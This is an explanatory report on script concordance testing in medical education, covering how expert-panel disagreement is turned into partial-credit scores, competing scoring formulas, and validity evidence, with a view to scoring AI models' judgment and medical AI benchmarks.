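# Scoring AI judgment when qualified experts disagree: what script concordance testing offers and where it fails

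## Why score a judgment that has no single right answer?

The script concordance test (SCT) is a written examination for medical students and practising doctors. The examinee reads a short, deliberately incomplete case and a proposed diagnosis, investigation or treatment, then learns one new fact and says how far it strengthens or weakens the proposal. Examiners compare the answer with those of a reference panel of experienced clinicians who each took the same test alone beforehand. An answer that only some of the panel chose still earns partial credit. Medical educators adopted this scoring because competent doctors often disagree. Researchers have since given such tests to language models.

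Stroke treatment shows how wide the differences can be. Thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a brain artery through a catheter, clearly helps some patients, but most of the trials that established this enrolled the most favourable cases, people under 80 who arrived early and had lost little brain tissue. Doctors have to decide about everyone else with much less evidence. In *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology*, Fahed, Darsaut and colleagues (2020) report a study in which 86 French specialists saw the same basic facts and brain images for the same 41 patients and answered yes or no to thrombectomy for each. Roughly a third of the patients met the criteria of the successful trials, a third seemed unsuitable for the procedure, and a third fell in a grey zone.

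One neurologist chose it for 30% of the patients and another for 90%. Among the specialists who perform the procedure themselves, the figure ranged from 37% to 98%. The physicians were nearly unanimous about a few patients, but for more than a third of the patients, at least a third of the physicians dissented. Agreement can look even worse in other specialties. In *Usefulness of antero-posterior radiograph and variability of management in non-major thoracolumbar injuries*, a pilot study at one centre, four consultant spinal surgeons reviewed the same injured patients and never all chose the same plan. Chance-corrected agreement between any two of them was close to zero.

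Suppose an examiner turns one of the grey-zone stroke patients into an exam question. Say 50 of the 86 physicians would remove the clot and 36 would not (the numbers are invented). A conventional answer key would mark "yes" as correct, so 36 people who routinely handle such patients would score zero. A student who answered "no" because she had never heard of thrombectomy would also score zero. The examiner could instead notice the split in advance and drop the question, but then the exam would not test judgment about patients of this kind.

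None of this proves that the 36 are right. Partial credit makes sense only if their dissent comes from something better than error, and a count of votes can't show whether it does.

### Four sources of disagreement

Deroover, Knight and colleagues (2022) combined a literature review with expert interviews in *Why do experts disagree?* and identified ten causes of disagreement, including incompetence, conflicting motives, missing evidence and the randomness of the world. Four broader categories are enough for scoring, grouped by how an examiner should respond to them: slips and misread questions, different information or experience, different readings of the same evidence, and different values.

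A panellist who misunderstands the question or ticks the wrong end of the scale has not expressed a judgment. One way to check for this is to ask the same person again. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study of pathologists who read the same breast biopsies twice. On samples with atypical cells, they agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. Much of that inconsistency probably reflects real uncertainty about hard slides rather than carelessness, but it means that some apparent disagreement between experts comes from individual experts being inconsistent.

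Differences of information are more common than they appear. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed HealthBench, a medical AI benchmark in which physicians graded whether a model's response met a stated criterion. The graders split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. For a subset, other physicians had already labelled the kind of uncertainty in each prompt. In that subset, graders split on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, but on 13.4% where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, about the same as the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty.

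That result casts doubt on the idea that experts split mostly over medicine's hard questions. The evidence is limited, because the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, 94% of the cases had just two graders, and grading a chatbot's reply differs from treating a patient. But script concordance test writers deliberately leave out information to imitate the uncertainty of practice, so two panellists may differ only because each has imagined a different patient.

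*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) is a study of AI advice to molecular tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists match cancer treatments to a tumour's genetics. Two oncologists reviewed 50 of its cases. One agreed with the benchmark's label every time and the other on 34. In seven of the 16 disputed cases, the first oncologist insisted on knowing the patient's general fitness and previous treatment, while the second accepted the molecular evidence already on file. A clearer instruction about how much information is enough might well have prevented those seven disagreements. Differences in experience are harder to remove, because an examiner can add a missing laboratory result to a question but cannot give every expert the same years of practice.

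Experts with the same facts can still read them differently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies were concordant 75.3% of the time, and only 48% of the time for atypical samples. *Ethical and management dilemmas in the care of the newborn*, a review of decisions about infants born at the limit of viability, found that some physicians were more optimistic about the outlook than others. Nobody yet knows whether the infant will survive, but enough follow-up could show whose forecasts were better.

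Doctors can also disagree because their values differ. Two doctors may agree on the exact probability of a side effect but disagree on whether the benefit is worth it. Follow-up data cannot settle that question, or how much suffering a small chance of survival justifies. *Variability of the impact of adverse events on physicians' decision making* found that physicians differ substantially in how much importance they give to the same adverse events, although it did not measure which treatments they chose. The review of newborn care lists moral and religious context among the influences on treatment, along with the diagnosis and the hospital's resources.

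In scoring, legitimate disagreement means differences in interpretation or values among people competent to judge, and any differences in experience that remain once the examiner has made the question as complete as intended. It excludes disagreement caused by slips, misreadings or accidental gaps in information, which the examiner should fix first. It also excludes financial interest, which Deroover and colleagues list among the causes of disagreement but which is no reason to award a mark. A contested item is a question on which qualified experts still disagree after these fixes.

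Panellists may disagree on a contested item because they read the evidence differently or because they hold different values, and the distinction matters even though the vote counts can look identical. If they split 60 to 40 over an infant's chances, there is some reason to give the larger group more credit, because a reading can be accurate and more independent readings support its answer. The same split over how much disability is acceptable shows how common each value is on that particular panel.

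Asking experts for their reasons helps to distinguish the causes of their disagreement, though the reasons are often mixed. Clinicians in *Clinicians' management strategies for patients with dyspepsia* proposed anything from advice without drugs to surgery for the same patient with indigestion. They said the decision was hard because of poor evidence, their lack of competence in interpreting test results, and patients who asked for treatments that had no reported benefit. An examiner would want to treat each of these reasons differently.

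### How medicine usually avoids the problem

Most of medicine eliminates expert disagreement rather than scoring it, often by having the experts meet until they agree or by circulating their answers until opinion converges. Fahed and colleagues object that this throws away information, because a split can reveal a gap in medical knowledge or a poor practice that needs correcting. They used the split over thrombectomy to argue for further trials, which is a good use of disagreement when a trial is possible.

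Research on diagnostic tests has a more formal procedure. To measure a new test's accuracy, researchers need to know which patients have the disease, and often no single examination can establish this. In a panel diagnosis, a group of experts decides each case from all the available data. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 studies that used panel diagnosis in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*. The panels were small; of the 63 studies that gave a number, 29 used two experts. Most panels decided in a joint meeting, where, as Bertens and colleagues note, members influence one another, which can improve or worsen their decisions. Researchers handled disagreements by further discussion, by bringing in another expert or more information, or by taking a vote, and one study counted the disease as absent when experts disagreed. Only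 29 of the 81 studies reported how they dealt with disagreement, so it is hard to say how much there was.

Some panels are more careful. In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, three physicians labelled each patient without seeing one another's labels or the result of the new test, and at least two had to agree. They could also answer "indeterminate". This procedure seems reasonable for diagnosis, because the patient either has a bacterial infection or does not, the researchers need one label to calculate accuracy, and several readers are likely to do better than one. The reasoning is weaker when the question is what to do for the patient, because the majority may then reflect a shared preference as much as a shared reading of the case. Even for diagnosis, the final label hides how close the vote was. *What Does It Mean for a Medical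 AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that when specialists disagree over whether a cell in a bone marrow sample is a plasma cell, a majority vote suppresses the disagreement and leaves a label that looks like a fact.

Excluding disputed cases is simpler still, but an examiner who removed every patient in the stroke study on whom a third or more of the physicians dissented would lose over a third of the portfolio. The remaining patients would largely be ones on whom a good protocol might do as well as a good doctor.

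### The origin of partial credit

The alternative is to keep the experts' answers as they are and base the marks on them. Norman (1985), in *Objective measurement of clinical performance*, introduced the aggregate score technique for students who had just examined a simulated patient. The students listed items under diagnosis, investigations and management, and each list was scored against the lists of a criterion group. Norcini and colleagues published on the approach in 1990. Neither paper concerned script concordance. Bernard Charlin and colleagues proposed the method for concordance tests in 1998, according to *Examination of the Aggregate Scoring Method in a Judgment Concordance Test* (Deschênes, Dionne and colleagues, 2023).

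Under aggregate scoring, the answer that most panellists chose (the modal answer) earns full credit, and any other answer earns credit in proportion to the number of panellists who chose it. The guide *Script concordance testing* (Lubarsky, Dory, Charlin and colleagues, 2013) states the underlying assumption that the modal answer reflects the best available reasoning, and that the other panellists' answers reflect differences of interpretation that may still have clinical value. This is plausible when panellists read an ambiguous scan differently, but if a panellist misread the question, the same rule gives credit to anyone who makes the same mistake.

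Educators later extended the format from clinical reasoning to ethics and professionalism. In a judgment concordance test (JCT), the examinee rates how appropriate a professional's behaviour is in a described situation. The JCT is the closest thing medical education has to a test of conduct, and its answers probably depend more on values than answers about clinical reasoning do.

### Reliability, validity and the answer key

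Any such score has to be both reliable and valid, and it can be one without the other. Reliability is the degree to which scores would stay the same if comparable items, panellists or occasions replaced the ones used. If a doctor ranks near the top against one panel and near the bottom against another panel of equally good clinicians, the ranking is weak evidence of the doctor's ability. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of the score. A test might rank doctors the same way every time but measure only how conventional they are. It would be reliable, but an examining board would be wrong to use it to certify good judgment.

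The same checks apply to AI benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of marking a model's responses, and its answer key specifies which responses count as correct. The key may be a single label for each question or a list of criteria for a grader. Answer keys often contain errors, though people tend to treat them as the truth, and a model that matches such a key perfectly reproduces its errors. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists each checked 120 images from each of two public collections of chest X-rays, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels.

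Replacing a bad answer key with clinicians' opinions helps only up to a point. *Position* (2026), a paper on the neglect of treatment outcomes in medical AI, shows why with a table of 5,105 examples on which two clinicians and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each answered yes or no. The counts imply that the model agreed with a given clinician about 78% of the time, slightly more often than the clinicians agreed with each other (75%). The model could still be much less accurate than the clinicians. If the shared answer is correct wherever all three agree, and the model is wrong everywhere else, then the clinicians are right 87.6% of the time and the model 66.2%, with every count in the table unchanged. Ruling this out requires evidence from outside the panel, such as what happened to the patients.

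This is a serious difficulty for a test that consists entirely of comparing answers with a panel's. The argument for trying anyway is that a key with one answer per question is also flawed. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that such a key treats a model that made a mistake the same as one that agreed with the minority physician. They recommend keeping the full spread of expert answers so that evaluators can tell the two apart. Aggregate scoring, used with medical students since the 1990s, is a version of this approach.

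The question for the rest of the discussion is whether credit based on expert disagreement can also measure a model's judgment on contested conduct, such as when an assistant should refuse a request, defer to its user, report what it has found or act on its own. Further trials could show which of the French physicians chose better for their stroke patients. No comparable trial is expected for many decisions about AI conduct, so scoring would have to rely more on the panel's answers than it does in medicine.

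## How does a script concordance test turn expert answers into a score?

Each case in a script concordance test has about three questions. Each question gives a proposal ("if you were thinking of"), adds a new fact ("and then you find"), and ends with "this hypothesis becomes". The examinee completes the sentence by choosing a number, usually from -2 to +2.

In an example by Lubarsky and colleagues, a 58-year-old woman comes to the emergency department after two weeks of intermittent vertigo. She feels well between episodes. In the first question, the proposed diagnosis is benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, an inner-ear disorder in which moving the head triggers a spell of spinning, and the new information is that her episodes last 30 minutes. In the second, the diagnosis is transient ischaemic attacks, brief interruptions of the brain's blood supply, and the new information is a history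 of high blood pressure. In the third, the diagnosis is Ménière's disease, another inner-ear disorder, and the new information is that a surgeon recently removed a skin lesion.

The questions are independent, so the examinee has to disregard the 30-minute episodes when considering the blood pressure. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) advises test writers to change the hypothesis from one question to the next, because examinees who see the same hypothesis twice in a row may combine the facts from both questions.

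The skin lesion presumably has nothing to do with the vertigo, so the sensible answer is 0. Fournier and colleagues stress that 0 means "this fact makes no difference", not that the examinee has no opinion. They also note that novices find it hard to say with confidence that a fact is irrelevant. The scale therefore has no option for "I don't know", and an examinee who is lost still has to pick a number.

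### What the numbers mean

For a diagnosis, Lubarsky and colleagues label the five points "ruled out or almost ruled out", "less likely", "neither more nor less likely", "more likely" and "certain or almost certain". Fournier and colleagues instead label +2 "very likely", while *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test* (Sibert, Darmoni and colleagues, 2005) labels it "it can only be this hypothesis". A urologist might choose +2 if it means "very likely" but +1 if +2 means "it can only be this hypothesis", without changing their mind about the patient. Lubarsky and colleagues recommend avoiding absolute labels at the ends so that people will use the whole scale.

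Their own labels have a different problem: the middle three describe a change in how likely the hypothesis is, while the two at the ends describe how likely it is after the change. Suppose a doctor is nearly certain of a diagnosis and then learns a mildly supportive fact. The diagnosis is now more likely (+1) and also almost certain (+2), so both answers are true. Two panellists who agree completely could tick different boxes, and the scoring key would record a disagreement. This should be uncommon because cases are supposed to start out uncertain, but better wording could prevent it.

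Tests of professional conduct use a different scale. Deschênes and colleagues wrote a judgment concordance test about offering health care in both of Canada's official languages. In one item, a physiotherapist gives a patient her home exercises in French, and the patient then asks for them in English so that her English-speaking husband can help. The examinee rates what the physiotherapist did as very relevant, relevant, not very relevant or irrelevant. The scale has no midpoint because the format's designers wanted to force a judgment.

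### Script theory and what the test leaves out

The "script" in the test's name comes from cognitive psychology. According to script theory, people store knowledge of familiar situations as organised sets of expectations. A doctor's script for an illness links its usual symptoms, causes and treatments, and it becomes more refined with each patient the doctor sees.

Lubarsky and colleagues give the example of a young woman with a severe headache on the left side. Her doctor thinks of migraine almost at once and expects to hear about nausea and sensitivity to light, either of which would support the diagnosis. Fever and a stiff neck would not fit migraine and would bring to mind a second script, the one for meningitis. The doctor would then weigh further findings against both scripts.

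A test question imitates one step of this process. The proposed diagnosis should activate a script in the examinee's mind, and the examinee chooses a number to show how well the new fact fits that script. The theory predicts that people with richer scripts will give answers closer to those of experienced clinicians.

The question supplies both the hypothesis and the fact, so it can't test whether the examinee would have thought of the hypothesis or looked for the fact. A doctor who would have sent the headache patient home without taking her temperature could still do well on a question that mentions her fever. The test covers only the interpretation of data. Lubarsky and colleagues say that it does not cover generating hypotheses or gathering information, and that it is in a sense misleading to say that it evaluates clinical reasoning. The same limitation would matter in a test of AI conduct,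 since an assistant often has to notice that a request raises a problem before it can judge what to do.

Script theory supports the format of the questions better than the scoring. It gives a reason to expect experienced doctors to read a new finding in similar ways, but it doesn't justify giving half a mark to an answer chosen by half as many doctors as the most popular answer.

### The aggregate formula

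Written as a formula, with n for the number of panellists who chose an answer, the aggregate rule is:

credit = n(answer) / n(modal answer)

In an invented example, a panel of ten answers the question about positional vertigo. Two panellists answer -2, four answer -1, three answer 0, one answers +1 and nobody answers +2. The most common answer is -1, with four panellists, so the credit for each answer is the number of panellists who gave it divided by 4. The credits from -2 to +2 are therefore 0.5, 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A student who thinks the 30-minute episodes make no difference answers 0 and earns 0.75 of a mark. The examiner adds up the student's credits over the whole test, divides by the number of questions and multiplies by 100.

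Dividing by the modal count rather than the panel size gives every question the same maximum of one mark. The modal answer therefore earns full credit however few panellists chose it. In this example, four of the ten panellists chose -1, and a student who also chooses it gets one mark, the same as if all ten had chosen it.

The formula gives odd results when the panel is very divided. If two panellists chose each of the five answers, every answer would earn full credit and the question could not distinguish between examinees. If five chose -2 and five chose +2, both of these opposite answers would earn full credit, and an examinee would lose credit only by giving an answer that no panellist chose. Lubarsky and colleagues look for questions on which the panel's answers cluster around a mode, and regard an even scatter as a sign that the question is too ambiguous. That is reasonable advice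 for a medical exam, but it means the formula works best when experts disagree only mildly.

A panel can also be wrong. Lubarsky and colleagues demonstrate the scoring on the same vertigo question with a made-up panel of 15, in which eight members answer +1, five answer +2 and two answer 0. Those answers receive credits of 1, 0.625 and 0.25, while -1 and -2 receive nothing. But attacks of benign paroxysmal positional vertigo usually last less than a minute, so an attack of half an hour should count against the diagnosis. If a real panel answered this way, a student who knew how long the attacks last and answered -1 or -2 would get zero, and nothing in the scoring would reveal the panel's mistake.

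### The objection from direction

The best-known complaint about the formula is that it gives zero to any answer nobody on the panel chose, however close that answer is to the panel's. Suppose every panellist answers +1. An examinee who answers +2 has seen that the new fact supports the diagnosis but overrated its strength, and gets the same zero as one who answers -2 and takes supporting evidence as grounds for ruling the diagnosis out. Deschênes and colleagues attribute this objection to *The psychometric properties of five scoring methods* (Bland, Kreiter and Gordon, 2005). Bland and colleagues also worried more generally that educational assessments need a single best answer, which the script concordance test did not have.

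How unfair the zero is depends partly on what the labels mean. If +2 means "very likely", the first examinee has made a small error and deserves some credit. If it means that no other diagnosis is possible, the examinee has ruled out every alternative on weak evidence, which can be dangerous in practice. Even then, it is hard to see why the two mistakes should get the same score. Aggregate scoring ignores the order of the answers, so an examiner could shuffle the five labels without changing anyone's credit.

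Distance scoring uses the order. The examiner picks a reference point, either the panel's modal answer or its mean, and takes away credit in proportion to how far the examinee's answer lies from it:

credit = 1 - |answer - reference point| / 4

The 4 is the length of the scale from -2 to +2. Single-best-answer scoring is simpler and gives one mark for the modal answer and none for the rest. A compromise method averages the aggregate credit and the distance-to-mode credit, so an answer loses marks for being far from the mode as well as for being unpopular. *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* (Goos, Schubach and colleagues, 2016) credits this method to Wilson.

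The invented panel's mean answer is -0.7. The five methods score its question as follows.

| | -2 | -1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellists choosing the answer (invented) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Aggregate | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Single best answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance to mode | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Distance to mean | 0.675 | 0.925 | 0.825 | 0.575 | 0.325 |
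| Aggregate with distance penalty | 0.625 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

All five methods rank -1 first, and all but single-best-answer scoring put +2 alone in last place. They differ in how much credit they give the answers in between. Distance to the mean gives 0.325 for +2, which no panellist chose and which points the opposite way from most of the panel. It also gives nobody full marks, because the mean falls between two points of the scale. When the mode is 0, the distance-to-mode formula deducts at most half a mark, because no answer is more than two steps away. Some examiners therefore divide by the distance from the mode to the farther end of the scale, so that the worst answer scores zero on every question.

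Distance scoring fixes the direction problem by treating the labels as evenly spaced numbers, but the spacing may be uneven. The step from "more likely" to "almost certain" is arguably much bigger than the step from "no change" to "more likely".

Scoring by distance to the mean does even worse on a split panel. If half the panellists answer -2 and half answer +2, their mean is 0. An examinee who answers 0 then gets full marks for a view that no panellist holds, while the panellists' own answers get half a mark each. A careful examiner would throw out a diagnostic question with that pattern. But on a question about conduct, experts may split because their values differ. The pattern could then accurately reflect expert opinion, and it would be a bad mistake to give full marks to an answer none of them chose.

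Another fix is to merge the points on each side of the scale, so that answers count only as "less", "no change" or "more". Bland and colleagues tried several versions of this. In the invented panel, six members now say the diagnosis is less likely, three see no change and one says more likely, so the aggregate credits become 1, 0.5 and 0.17. The old answer -2 rises from half a mark to a full mark. This removes the objection about +1 and +2, but a student who can't tell weak evidence from near-proof no longer loses marks for it.

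Merging the five-point scale into three points can change which answer is best. Suppose three panellists choose -2, three choose -1 and four choose 0. The most common answer on the five-point scale is 0, "no change", with four votes. Merging -2 and -1 into "less likely" gives that answer six votes, so it becomes the most common.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Raw percentages from different methods aren't comparable. On the invented question, someone who picked answers at random would average 50% under aggregate scoring, 20% under single-best-answer scoring and 66.5% under distance to the mean. The panellists would average 75%, 40% and 81%. So a raw score of 65% is well above chance under aggregate scoring but slightly below chance under distance to the mean.

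Goos and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling, using a procedure that Charlin and others had proposed. It fixes the experts' mean at 80 and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely their scores spread, at 5:

rescaled score = 80 + 5 × (raw score - experts' mean) / experts' standard deviation

A rescaled score of 75 is one expert standard deviation below the experts' mean, whichever scoring method produced it. Lubarsky and colleagues describe a proposal to set the pass mark two standard deviations below that mean, which is 70 on this scale. They also mention four standard deviations, or 60, for students early in their training. Under any one method, rescaling changes how far below the experts the examinees appear to be but keeps them in the same order.

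That distance depends on how the examiner scores the experts, whose own answers make up the key. On the invented question, the one panellist who chose +1 earns 0.25, but she would get zero if her own vote were left out of the key, because nobody else chose +1. If the examiner scores each panellist against the other nine, the panel's average on the question drops from 75% to 60%.

In Deschênes and colleagues' test of bilingual care, the 14 experts averaged 81.9% (SD 8.1 points) when their own answers counted towards the key and 76.2% (SD 8.9 points) when they didn't.

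The gap is big enough to decide whether a candidate passes. A raw score of 65% on that test becomes 69.6 with the first pair of figures, just below a pass mark of 70, and 73.7 with the second. Deschênes and colleagues favour leaving out each expert's own answers, which treats experts and candidates alike, and they complain that in many published studies the researchers don't explain which calculation they used. Counting the experts' own answers also exaggerates the difference between experts and students, which researchers often cite as evidence that the test works.

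### What happened when researchers compared the methods

Bland and colleagues gave a test on kidney disease to 85 examinees and built the key from eight experts' answers. They scored everyone by the usual aggregate formula on a five-point scale and by four alternatives on a three-point scale (aggregate, single best answer, distance to mode and distance to mean). Scores from all five methods correlated highly with one another and rose similarly with experience. Two of the alternatives performed as well as the usual method, and single-best-answer scoring with three choices gave much the same results as aggregate scoring with five. If that holds generally, partial credit makes scoring more complex for little gain.

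Goos and colleagues found a bigger difference. They wrote 52 questions about 18 patients with acute abdominal pain and tested 56 medical students in Freiburg, Germany. The panel was 16 surgeons from four teaching hospitals. The researchers dropped questions and cases that correlated negatively with the rest of the test, then computed Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability that rises when different parts of a test rank people in the same order. Its usual maximum is 1, and test developers often want at least about 0.75. The students' scores below are rescaled so that the surgeons' mean is 80.

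| Scoring method | Cronbach's alpha | Students' mean | Lowest and highest student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | 0.75 | 63.9 | 31.0 and 83.2 |
| Aggregate with distance penalty | 0.76 | 62.5 | 24.6 and 85.0 |
| Distance to mean | 0.79 | 66.8 | 31.3 and 85.9 |
| Distance to mode | 0.77 | 62.8 | 18.3 and 86.8 |
| Single best answer | 0.68 | 71.2 | 49.1 and 83.9 |

Single-best-answer scoring did worst. It had the lowest alpha, and it put the average student less than two expert standard deviations below the surgeons, compared with more than three under aggregate scoring. The lower alpha may be partly due to test length, because the researchers had to leave out any question with two modal answers under this method, and shorter tests tend to be less reliable. But one would expect a lower alpha anyway, because giving full credit for one answer and none for the rest discards information about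 near misses.

The differences among the other four methods are small for a study of 56 students at one university. Goos and colleagues saw a moderate statistical advantage for distance scoring but thought content considerations favoured the aggregate methods. Another reason not to choose a method by its alpha alone is that some people avoid the ends of a rating scale whatever the question. This habit makes scores more consistent without making them better measures of judgment. Goos and colleagues raise this concern, citing a 2013 critique.

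The dissertation *A Psychometric Evaluation of Script Concordance Tests for Measuring Clinical Reasoning* applied six scoring methods to 522 scores on a problem-solving test and 1,040 on a test of emergency medicine. All six methods separated people at different levels of training. The three-point methods were less reliable than the five-point ones, which counts against Bland and colleagues' finding that three choices do about as well. The dissertation is probably the better guide on reliability because it had many more examinees, but it doesn't show that aggregate scoring is the best of the five-point methods.

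### How much the correlations settle

Goos and colleagues reported correlations ranging from 0.81, between distance to the mean and single best answer, to 0.99, between aggregate scoring with and without the distance penalty. Defenders of any of these methods could take this as evidence that the choice hardly matters.

The choice of scoring method can still matter a good deal for individual examinees. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.81 between two methods means that they put about one pair of students in five in opposite orders. At 0.99, it is fewer than one pair in 20. Deschênes (2023), in *Scoring methods in script concordance tests*, found a wider range of rank correlations, from 0.44 to 0.95, among five methods used to score a nursing test taken by 12 experts and 43 learners. At 0.44, roughly a third of pairs would change places. Median scores also differed substantially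 between methods. The sample was small, but the result suggests that scoring methods may not agree closely on every test.

Much of the agreement also comes from the scoring methods themselves, which all use the same panel's answers and give the most credit at or near the point where those answers cluster. For the invented panel, the aggregate and distance-to-mode credits for the five possible answers correlate at 0.97 before any student takes the test. The method with the distance penalty takes half of its credit from the aggregate formula, so its 0.99 correlation with the aggregate method is unsurprising.

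If scoring methods correlate highly, an examiner who only wants to rank students can usually choose the most convenient one, provided expert opinion on each question has one clear centre. High correlations between methods don't show that the panel was right, because an error in the panel's answers goes into every version of the key. They also don't settle where to put the pass mark, since two methods can rank people identically but place them at different distances from the experts.

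They also don't show what the test measures. The dissertation also used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain people's answers to many questions. If the tests measured one general skill at interpreting clinical data, most questions should have been strongly related to it. The relationships were weak under all six scoring methods, and the factors explained only a small part of the variation in scores.

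Weak relationships between questions are a problem for anyone who wants to report clinical judgment as a single number, but they don't rule it out. Fournier and colleagues point out that in clinical testing generally, success on one case poorly predicts success on another. The weak relationships could therefore reflect a bad test or a skill that varies from one kind of patient to the next.

The correlations also come from medical students, nurses and doctors, who answer in fairly similar ways. In an extreme example, every panellist answers +1 to every question. One examinee always answers +2, and another answers +1 to half of the questions and -2 to the rest. Aggregate scoring gives the first examinee 0% and the second 50%. Distance to the mode gives them 75% and 62.5%, which reverses their order. Few students would answer like either of them, but a language model might consistently choose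 the ends of the scale. The scoring method could then determine whether the model ranked above or below the students, even if the methods gave closely correlated scores for the students themselves.

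## Do higher scores show better clinical judgment?

A high score on a script concordance test shows that someone's answers resemble the panel's. Concluding that the person also has good clinical judgment requires further evidence. In 2011, Lubarsky and colleagues reviewed the published evidence and sorted it into five categories: the content of the questions, the thinking behind people's answers (which psychometricians call the response process), how the questions relate to each other, how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of using the test.

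Their verdict was broadly favourable. Test writers had clear guidelines for producing authentic, ill-defined cases, and the questions had high internal consistency. Scores correlated poorly with tests of factual knowledge, as one might expect if the test measures something else. Studies of the test's effects on education and of people's thinking gave only weak support. The weak evidence about thinking is a problem because the test is supposed to measure a way of thinking.

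Internal consistency can't show that higher scores reflect better clinical judgment, because every part of a test could be measuring the same wrong thing. It also isn't always high. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* reports an alpha of 0.31 for script concordance questions, compared with 0.92 for short-answer problems. The case for the test therefore depends mostly on how scores relate to training, other tests and practice, and on what people are thinking when they choose a number.

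### Scores usually rise with training

If experienced doctors have richer scripts, they should agree more with a panel of experts. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2019), in *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, gave 40 questions to 105 final-year students at an Australian medical school, 19 registrars (junior doctors training for general practice) and 13 experienced general practitioners. Seventeen specialists supplied the scoring key. The general practitioners averaged 70.39, significantly more than the students' 64.90. The registrars averaged 68.36, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

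Wan and colleagues also reviewed the past exam results of five cohorts. Students averaged 64.03 in the third year of a four-year course and 68.90 in the fourth, a rise of about half a standard deviation. With nearly 600 students in each year, chance is not a plausible explanation. There were only 13 general practitioners, so their average is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67.7 to 73.1.

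Researchers have made similar comparisons in other specialties. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (2009), Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues tested medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and qualified specialists. *Is the script concordance test a valid instrument* (2007) covers surgical residents' judgment during operations. In *Assessment of emergency medicine residents clinical reasoning* (2020), Steinberg, Cowan and colleagues tested 68 residents and 13 attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise them.

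| Study | Least experienced | In between | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Final-year students: 64.9 | Registrars: 68.4 | General practitioners: 70.4 |
| Lambert and colleagues | Students: 51.6 | Residents: 71.2 | Specialists: 76.7 |
| *Is the script concordance test a valid instrument* | First-year residents: 52.5 | Years 2 to 4: 62.4, 68.3, 75.7 | Fifth-year residents: 68.0 |
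| Steinberg and colleagues | First-year residents: 58.5 | Years 2 to 4: 62.2, 60.5, 61.5 | Attending physicians: 72.8 |

The surgical residents' scores dropped in the final year, and the emergency residents' scores hardly changed over four years of training. The attending physicians scored much higher than the residents, but they were also the panel, so part of their advantage may come from having their own answers in the key. In Deschênes and colleagues' test of bilingual care, this overlap raised panelists' scores by nearly six points.

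Even a steady rise in scores with training would be weak evidence that the test measures judgment, because several other things also increase with training, most obviously knowledge. In radiation oncology, residents scored nearly 20 points higher than students, while specialists scored only 5.5 points higher than residents. Medical students presumably know little about radiotherapy, so a quiz on basic facts might have shown the same large gap between students and residents.

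Familiarity with the format can also raise scores. Wan and colleagues cite a contrary result from another Australian university, where Year 6 students scored about five points lower than Year 5 students. The Year 6 students had less experience with this kind of question and were taking a practice test, whereas the Year 5 students' marks counted. These differences apparently outweighed an extra year of medical school. In Wan and colleagues' own comparison of third-year and fourth-year students, both exams counted, so the stakes can't explain the fourth-year students' higher scores, but familiarity might, because they had taken such an exam the year before. In the comparison with general practitioners, the doctors had little practice and no grade at stake, unlike the students, so the doctors' real lead may be wider than 5.5 points.

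Good judgment is harder to separate from resemblance to one's teachers. Steinberg and colleagues built their key from the answers of faculty in the residents' own programmes, and trainees pick up their teachers' habits along with their skills. A trainee who learns that the local surgeons like to operate early will agree more with a panel of local surgeons each year, whether or not operating early is good for patients. Richer scripts and greater conformity would both raise the score, so comparing group averages can't distinguish them.

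Progression studies would be more informative if they controlled for some of this, for example by testing whether experienced doctors still outscore junior doctors who do equally well on a factual exam. Similarly, newer language models tend to beat older ones on most tests, so a rise in scores from one generation to the next would be weak evidence that their judgment had improved.

### A separate skill or noise?

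If the test measures something other than factual knowledge, its scores should not correlate closely with scores on a factual exam. In Goos and colleagues' test on acute abdominal pain, script concordance scores accounted for only 0.9% of the variation in scores on a multiple-choice exam of factual knowledge (R² = 0.009, a correlation of just under 0.1). Goos and colleagues took this as a sign that the test measured something independent of factual knowledge.

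The script concordance test may instead have measured very little, since random numbers would also have been unrelated to the multiple-choice scores. The scores are unlikely to be purely random, because alpha was about 0.75 and random answers would give a value near zero. But Goos and colleagues dropped questions based on the same 56 students' answers, which tends to raise alpha, and a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale can raise it too. So the scores could be fairly consistent and still contain little information about judgment.

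It would also be strange if judgment about abdominal pain were unrelated to knowledge of it. In one of the questions, the proposed diagnosis is a twisted ovary and the new information is a raised level of a pregnancy hormone. An examinee who doesn't know what the hormone indicates can't work out the answer. A modest correlation with factual knowledge would have been more reassuring than none. Such a correlation may well exist, since with only 56 students the result is compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.35.

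Supporters of the test have been flexible about which correlations they count in its favour. Lubarsky and colleagues regarded poor correlations with factual tests as expected. Steinberg and colleagues describe an earlier study of their emergency medicine test that found a modest positive correlation with a national exam of clinical knowledge, and they accept this as evidence of validity. Each interpretation is reasonable alone, but if low and moderate correlations both support the test, we learn little about whether it works from finding either one.

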